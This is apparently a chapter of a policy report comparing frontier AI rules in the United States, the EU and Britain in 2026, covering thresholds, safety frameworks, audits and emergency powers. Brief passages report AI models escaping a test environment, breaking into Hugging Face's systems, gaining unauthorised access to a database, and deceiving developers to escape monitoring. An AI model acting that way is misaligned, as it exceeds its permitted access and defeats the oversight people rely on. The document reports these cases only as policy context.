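Weber and Ancker describe an experiment that measured perceived risk separately from willingness to take risks. People in China, the United States, Germany and Poland rated the risk of financial investments and said how much they would pay for them. Chinese participants saw the least risk and offered the most, while Americans saw the most risk and offered the least. Once the researchers accounted for these perceptions, the national differences in willingness to take risks disappeared.

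The Germans' answers were closer to the Chinese answers than to the American ones. Uncertainty avoidance scores would not have predicted this, since Germany scores higher than China and the United States. Weber and Hsee suggest that Chinese investors see less risk because they can count on family and friends to help if they lose money. In a later experiment, Chinese participants took more risk than Americans with money but not with academic work or medicine, where relatives cannot absorb the loss.

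If attitudes differ this much between money and medicine, a single national score is unlikely to predict how a country's public will feel about AI. Weber and Ancker found no established link between these differences and the precautionary policies of Europe and the United States.

### What citizens want and what officials do

Perceived danger also mattered in a more recent experiment on attitudes to AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. They varied these features at random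 to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

On average, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. People who thought AI was risky or had unpredictable consequences cared more about safety. Political ideology made no clear difference.

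The national results do not follow Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index. Agreement that AI needs regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, which all score below 50. It was lower in Germany and Brazil, which score 65 and 76, but it was also among the lowest in India, which scores 40. A person's sense that AI is unpredictable may therefore affect their views even though the index does not predict a country's views.

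Public opinion also predicts government policy poorly. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government authority to self-regulation by firms, yet Lundgren and Tallberg describe the official American approach as led by innovation and the market. The EU's approach was closest to what people wanted across the seven countries. British, German and American respondents had similar preferences about safety but live under very different AI rules, so much of the difference must come from something other than public demand.

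One possible reason is that officials resemble the elite more than the average voter. In the same experiment, people with high incomes, good education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did, though they also had a stronger preference for government authority. Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey officials, so this explanation is a guess. They also asked people about goals but not about standards of proof, and someone can put safety before innovation and still think a government should wait for clear evidence of harm before restricting a model.

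Laws may influence attitudes as well. In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) compared opinions of AI in 31 countries and found that people in richer, better educated and more democratic countries tended to be less positive about it. Howell suggests that people in such countries look to public institutions to tell them whether a new technology is safe, so the existence of AI regulation alone could change how safe they think AI is. A country's attitudes could then match its AI laws even if the attitudes had played no part in producing the laws.

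## Frontier AI rules in the United States

It is hard to separate the effects of culture from those of wealth, industry or politics when comparing countries, but comparing governments within one country holds much of the culture constant. Since 2023, the American federal government and three states have adopted rules for the same few AI developers, under the same constitution and similar legal practices. Their legislatures have voted for measures ranging from simple disclosure to a ban on releasing an unsafe model.

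### The federal reporting threshold of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold the EU later adopted, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

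Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president require companies to provide information for national defence, so the government did not have to show that any model was dangerous. This is consistent with Morag-Levine's theory, because she excludes war and defence from the usual American demand for proof.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation reflected a change of president rather than a change in American legal culture. However, all the state laws described below use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as does the main bill in Congress.

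### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, the bill required the developer to write a safety protocol and have the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

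SB 1047 would not have required developers to get official approval before releasing a model. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill therefore combined a precautionary duty with penalties that mostly depended on harm.

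Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected to rules made without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. A government could meet that standard before any model had hurt anyone, by measuring what models can do and how fast they are improving.

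Newsom also criticised the bill's trigger, arguing that a law covering only large, expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, many of which had reason to dislike the bill. The Los Angeles Times headlined its 2024 report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

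### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom enlisted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to develop the trajectory analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the resulting California report in June 2025. They advised the state to make developers disclose their safety practices, protect employees who raise concerns, give outside researchers legal cover to test models, and collect reports of incidents. They did not recommend official approval before release. Much of their evidence came from the history of other industries, such as tobacco and energy, so it only partly supplied the analysis Newsom had wanted. Disclosure is easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban, so their advice suited a state that still lacked that analysis.

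Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom accepted a trigger based on size after criticising one in 2024. The law omits the vetoed bill's ban on unsafe releases, which suggests that he had objected more to that bill's duties than to its trigger.

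### Who sets the thresholds under SB 53

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and applying safeguards based on the results. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers weapons assistance, autonomous crime and escape from human control. The law does not specify how capable a model must be to cross a threshold or which safeguards must follow.

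The company's promises are legally binding. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The Seoul commitments had no such penalty. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that can guide amateurs through a certain laboratory task until outside testers confirm the safeguards. If the company releases the model early, the Attorney General can sue without proving that anyone was in danger. If the company promises only that a committee will review the test results, it can comply by holding a meeting, as officials could under the first delta smelt plan.

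California also effectively lets each developer decide how much evidence triggers safeguards. In its framework, a developer can promise to apply them when a test is inconclusive, or only after a confirmed positive result.

Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework without anyone's consent, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. The law gives no official the power to stop a release, and a developer may publish its risk assessment on the same day as the model.

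The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that its model only repeats what is in textbooks, but not that a rival's model already gives the same advice. This is a limited version of the marginal-risk test that some researchers wanted in 2024. It avoids the problem in the leaded petrol case, where each source of lead could have been excused by the existence of the others.

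### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was supposed to produce evidence, but most of what the state has collected is still confidential. Incident reports and companies' assessments of the risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's emergency services office must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents by 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders have little information beyond what developers choose to put in their own documents.

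The definition of an incident may also be too narrow for a law meant to provide early warning, because it relies partly on a harm-based trigger. Developers must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. They must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* records that a model has gained unauthorised access to an outside database since the law passed. If such a break-in injured nobody, it would probably not count as a reportable incident.

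The Carnegie report calls on California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November 2026, the report still considered it an open question which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The law partly addresses this by requiring the state's technology department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

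### How New York lost its ban on unsafe releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if the developer had followed its own safety protocol.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which removed the ban. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendments as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks SB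 53.

Hochul's complaint was reasonable, because "unreasonable risk" specifies no test, score or probability. The legislature could have made the ban more specific by naming a test that a model must not pass, but New York dropped the ban and let developers write the specifics. The law firm Alston & Bird said the original Act would take effect on 19 March 2026, so the ban on unsafe releases may have been formally in force for eight days.

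The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the Act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowers the fines, but still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Act is also stronger than SB 53 because New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under it, while California gave no agency a comparable power over frameworks. The New York regulator could therefore ask for more detail than developers volunteer.

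### Audits in Illinois

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor must see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result.

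The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. But an audit would make it harder for the developer to ignore a clear promise in its framework, since the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days.

Under one section of the engrossed bill, from 2027 "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nobody evaluates the model. The penalty for failing to file the statement is $1,000 a day.

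The table applies the five questions to the three state laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative trigger | "computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" | The same amount of computing power | The same words as California |
| When does the duty start? | Framework for all large developers; report by the time of release | Much the same, from 2027 | Much the same, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
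| What triggers it? | Training computation, then revenue above $500 million; incidents | The same | The same |
| Who judges whether the condition holds? | The developer | The developer, under the regulator's rules | The developer; an auditor checks compliance |
| Who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive? | Whoever the developer's framework says; the state must prove a violation | The same | The same |
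| What is the consequence? | Disclosure, and any safeguards the framework promises | The same | The same, plus audits |

Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### Federal policy under Trump

Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI without putting binding federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to sue. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

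The administration has since shown more interest in testing. Around the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Neither the voluntary reviews nor the announcement of the task force obliges developers to do anything. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

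In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

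### The FRONTIER Act and the power to stop a model

Obernolte and Trahan then put their rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

The bill would place increasingly demanding duties on three groups of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a published framework and an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". Counting spending improves on SB 53, whose revenue test misses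 a new company with a large budget and few customers.

The verifier would do more than an Illinois auditor. It would judge whether safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test is close to the expected-cost rule from decision theory and requires the same numbers, which nobody can yet estimate reliably.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where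 the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, more than twice the average daily revenue of a company that just meets the $5 billion test.

The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, as American legal tradition suggests, but it is unclear how much it would have to prove. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is in turn a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary act because a risk exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" means the disaster must be close. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide between these readings without deferring to the Secretary.

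The emergency power is also not a fixed trigger. The Secretary would have to apply any test methods the department had published, but could act even if it had published none. The computing threshold is weak for a different reason, which is that officials could raise it but never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less training.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could no longer experiment with rules in these areas, but the federal government could stop a model, a power that none of those three laws provides. The bill would also require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

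LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the committee to take it up in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

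The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a stricter proposal on 4 December. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026) would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute named no sponsor or bill number, so the text is model legislation and not yet a bill before Congress.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What must the developer write? | Does the law hold the developer to it? | Can the government stop a release? |
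|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government | No | No |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety protocol | Yes | Yes, through a court |
| SB 53 | In force | Framework with thresholds | Yes, with fines | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Replaced in March 2026 | Safety protocol | Yes, with fines | Yes, through a court |
| RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Framework with thresholds | Yes, with fines | No |
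| SB 315 | In force from January 2027, frameworks from 2028 | Framework with thresholds | Yes, with fines and audits | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Framework with thresholds, meeting federal minimum standards | Yes, with fines and audits | Yes, by emergency order |

### Whether officials should approve models before release

Supporters of pre-release approval can argue that the state laws intervene too late. If a company may publish its risk assessment on the day it releases a model, outsiders cannot object beforehand, and a fine months later does not undo any harm the model has caused. Requiring approval would also give companies a reason to develop better tests, since they could not sell a model without showing it was safe.

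AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. An official may learn little about this year's model from a test that was hard last year. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough, and expects government agencies to struggle to hire the necessary experts. Private testers might not solve the problem. Before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities and were paid by the banks that sold them. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would need a licence and proof of independence, but the developer would still hire them.

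An approval system can also fail because officials delay decisions. European governments stopped approving genetically engineered crops for almost six years. A future administration could likewise stop approving AI models, or approve its allies' models quickly and leave others waiting. Deadlines would limit these delays, but would pressure officials to approve models they had not finished testing.

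Much of this disagreement depends on how a company releases a model. An emergency order could still work after release if the company keeps the weights on its own servers, but not once it has published them. The case for requiring approval is therefore much stronger when a company plans to publish a highly capable model's weights than when it plans to offer the same model as an online service. None of the three state laws makes this distinction. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing weights may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new report but not approval. Even Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise.

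### What changed while the culture stayed the same

Party control partly explains the American record. Democratic governors signed all three state laws, and a Republican president revoked the federal reporting duty. But Democrats decided the most important disputes among themselves. In California and New York, Democratic legislatures voted to ban unsafe releases, and Democratic governors removed the ban.

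Some Republicans have also supported frontier AI rules. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and half the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors are Republicans. California's SB 53, by contrast, had only Democratic sponsors and passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Illinois vote is weak evidence of Republican enthusiasm, since Democrats could have passed the bill alone. Still, disclosure and audits seem to attract support from both parties more easily than a ban does.

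Industry's influence is easiest to see in what governors removed. Newsom cited California's AI companies when he vetoed SB 1047, and the law he later signed required a practice the major developers had already adopted. This fits the prediction that a state with many leading developers will choose disclosure over a stop. New York fits less well because it has far fewer leading developers and still dropped its ban, though companies can lobby wherever they do business. Advocacy groups also helped set the agenda. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, names three as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

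Legislators passed the first two state laws before the security failures of 2026, so those incidents can't explain them. The incidents may have more influence in Congress. After one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, another Democrat, led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Neither effort had produced a law by December.

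Copying best explains the wording of the laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three states use "the same core regulatory template". The computing threshold goes back to Biden's order, and the FRONTIER Act's rule on auditors' financial interests is almost identical to the one in Illinois. The three laws are closer to one choice made in California, with additions, so they are not three independent signs of what American culture prefers.

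That choice only partly fits the theories of American culture. Jasanoff's account predicts a measurable trigger, and 10²⁶ operations is one. It also predicts that Americans will distrust private judgement, but these laws let each company decide which capabilities are dangerous. Kagan's account predicts severe penalties and frequent lawsuits, but the fines are small, and only the state attorney general can sue for them under SB 53 and SB 315. The engrossed Illinois bill explicitly denies private citizens the right to sue, although California uses such lawsuits to enforce its chemical warning law, Proposition 65.

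## Frontier AI rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to take a dangerous model off the market. None of the three American state laws gives officials that power. Britain has a respected government institute that tests frontier models but no law written for them.

### How a model comes under the AI Act

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. The legal trigger is therefore capability, and the amount of training computation determines who has to show whether a model meets it.

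Under Article 52, a developer planning a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can calculate the total in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts.

To rebut the presumption, the developer must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. These arguments must concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the developer cannot demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk, the Commission must reject the arguments and the classification stands, so inconclusive evidence counts against the developer.

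The claim a developer has to disprove is partly relative, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* measures high-impact capabilities against those of the most advanced models. That makes sense for identifying frontier models, but a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon does not become harmless when a better model appears. A developer whose model has fallen behind might have a good argument that it is no longer among the most advanced, but a poor argument that it isn't dangerous.

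The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. This partly deals with efficient models that stay below the threshold, but only if someone notices them. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

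The Commission must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed FRONTIER Act gives officials that much freedom.

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, *Article 55* requires its developer to evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health and safety, so these duties apply before anyone is injured. But the article does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much, or which safeguards are enough.

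### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is the EU's attempt to fill that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can choose whether to sign.

A signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It divides each risk into tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory then explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and why.

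Developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but they have to choose it early. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that fixing the criteria in advance keeps a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This does less to stop a company from choosing a high tolerance at the start.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), comparing the code with companies' own frameworks, calls this a "go/no-go" decision. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce it before proceeding. It can add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

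The code also covers uncertain test results, which SB 53 leaves to each company. Signatories must apply a safety margin that reflects the limits of their tests and the uncertainty about their safeguards. For example, a developer might set its threshold at a model that doubles amateurs' success rate on a laboratory task. Suppose a trial finds that its model multiplies the rate by 1.6, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.3. Without a margin, the developer could report that the model is below the threshold, but a margin wide enough to cover the range would require it to treat the model as having crossed. The code does not set the width of the margin, so a company could still argue for a narrow one.

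The same caution applies to how thoroughly developers must work. They must use at least state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler methods.

Signatories also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's duty to report stolen weights applies only if the theft causes a death or injury.

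### Who signed, and what signing changes

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. According to the text reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Signing mainly spares a company from devising its own method and persuading officials that it works.

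Signing also does not prove that a company complies. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission could not fine a signatory simply for breaking the code by ignoring its own risk tiers. It would have to find a breach of the Act, such as a failure to mitigate systemic risk, though the broken commitment would be strong evidence. In California, by contrast, breaking a published framework is itself a violation.

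The EU rules and SB 53 differ far more in their maximum penalties than in their legal theory. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

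The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can evaluate models before release.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request mitigation if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A developer that refuses either request can be fined. Oddly, the evidence requirement doesn't apply to withdrawal, which the article allows "where necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want a scientific assessment behind a withdrawal, as European judges did when ministers banned antibiotics in animal feed.

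So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser on testing. The Commission has consulted on draft rules for choosing outside experts to evaluate models and for proceedings that could end in a fine, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

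Capacity may limit the office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Those staff have to assess models that companies spend billions of dollars building.

In the summer's best-known incident, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. OpenAI already had a duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting it, so the next such incident will be a better test of the rules.

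### What the 2026 simplification package changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to make it easier to comply with, but did not soften its frontier rules. The amendments left the classification of general-purpose models, the duties under Article 55 and the Commission's powers over these models intact.

The delays concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most rules for these systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

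For frontier developers, the package removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, so the Commission can no longer use that power to make the risk tiers binding on Meta. But the package gave the AI Office more authority over products, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. For these products, AI Office staff can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties.

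The EU thus postponed rules for familiar uses of AI, where some harms are already well documented, and kept those for catastrophic risks that remain disputed. This is hard to explain by either a general preference for precaution or a general move away from it. The simplest explanation is that the frontier rules cover a few large companies, mostly foreign, while the high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European ones.

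### Is the AI Act a form of licensing?

The AI Act lets developers release frontier models without prior approval, though both critics and admirers sometimes mistake it for precautionary licensing. A signatory normally gives the AI Office a report on a model by the time of release, but it does not have to wait for a reply. If officials do nothing, the model stays on sale, whereas under Europe's law on engineered crops, official inaction kept a crop off the market.

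Still, the EU rules share two features with licensing. The developer must assess the danger before release, and it bears the burden of proof if it wants to escape the systemic-risk category. But the developer does not have to satisfy an outside judge first. This matters most for models with published weights, because no order can recall them.

Another objection, raised in the debate over Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is that the AI Act is not conditional regulation because it imposes duties at once, whether or not a model has shown a dangerous capability. This is a fair description of Article 55, which requires a developer to evaluate its model, secure it and report incidents even if the model turns out to be harmless.

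But every if-then commitment needs some duty to test, because otherwise nobody finds out whether the "if" condition has been met. Karnofsky's tripwires also depended on regular testing of models that might prove harmless. The better question is whether the more burdensome requirements, safeguards and a halt, depend on the test results.

Under the code, a developer can go ahead with a model in an acceptable risk tier but must first reduce the risk if the tier is unacceptable. METR (2025) drew mainly on the code's safety chapter for its example framework for developers. The Commission's power to request mitigation also depends on what an evaluation finds.

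The counter-evidence is limited because the tiers are in a voluntary code, not in the Act. A company outside the code might satisfy the Commission with a method that has no tiers. So the Act imposes an unconditional duty to look for danger and control it, and the code turns the duty to control it into conditional promises. This is more demanding than SB 53, which does not require a company to promise to withhold anything.

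### Testing without a regulator in Britain

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. AISI tests frontier models, often before release, and tells the developers what it finds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting technical experts to government despite lower pay. They also warn that AISI's access to unreleased models is under threat, because it has no legal power to demand it and depends on developers' goodwill.

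In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme, the UK's new Labour government promised to legislate for the most powerful AI models. It later described this as "binding requirements on the handful of companies" that develop them. More than two years after the speech, no such law exists. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that ministers were still struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

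In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, disclosure of an incident, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The last gap is the most serious, because if AISI's testers conclude that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and the company disagrees, the company can still release it.

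The other gaps include the lack of defined risk thresholds, mandatory incident reporting, safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment. The EU now at least partly addresses each of these. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, where EU law is weak.

One binding proposal is before Parliament. In October the government introduced a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are based. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that officials would have very broad discretion. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a package of security plans, announced shortly before the clause, that included a new approach to incident response. If it passes, the clause could close the gap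 in government access to models, but access alone would not establish what a company must do after a bad result.

Britain has reasons to hesitate before regulating frontier AI. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) gets its influence from working closely with them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. A legal right to inspect models would make AISI less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but a badly designed law could lead them to withdraw the informal cooperation from which it learns most.

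The table gives the answers to the five questions for both jurisdictions as of early December 2026. The EU has two columns because the Act and the code differ on most of the questions.

| | EU: AI Act | EU: Code of Practice, for signatories | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
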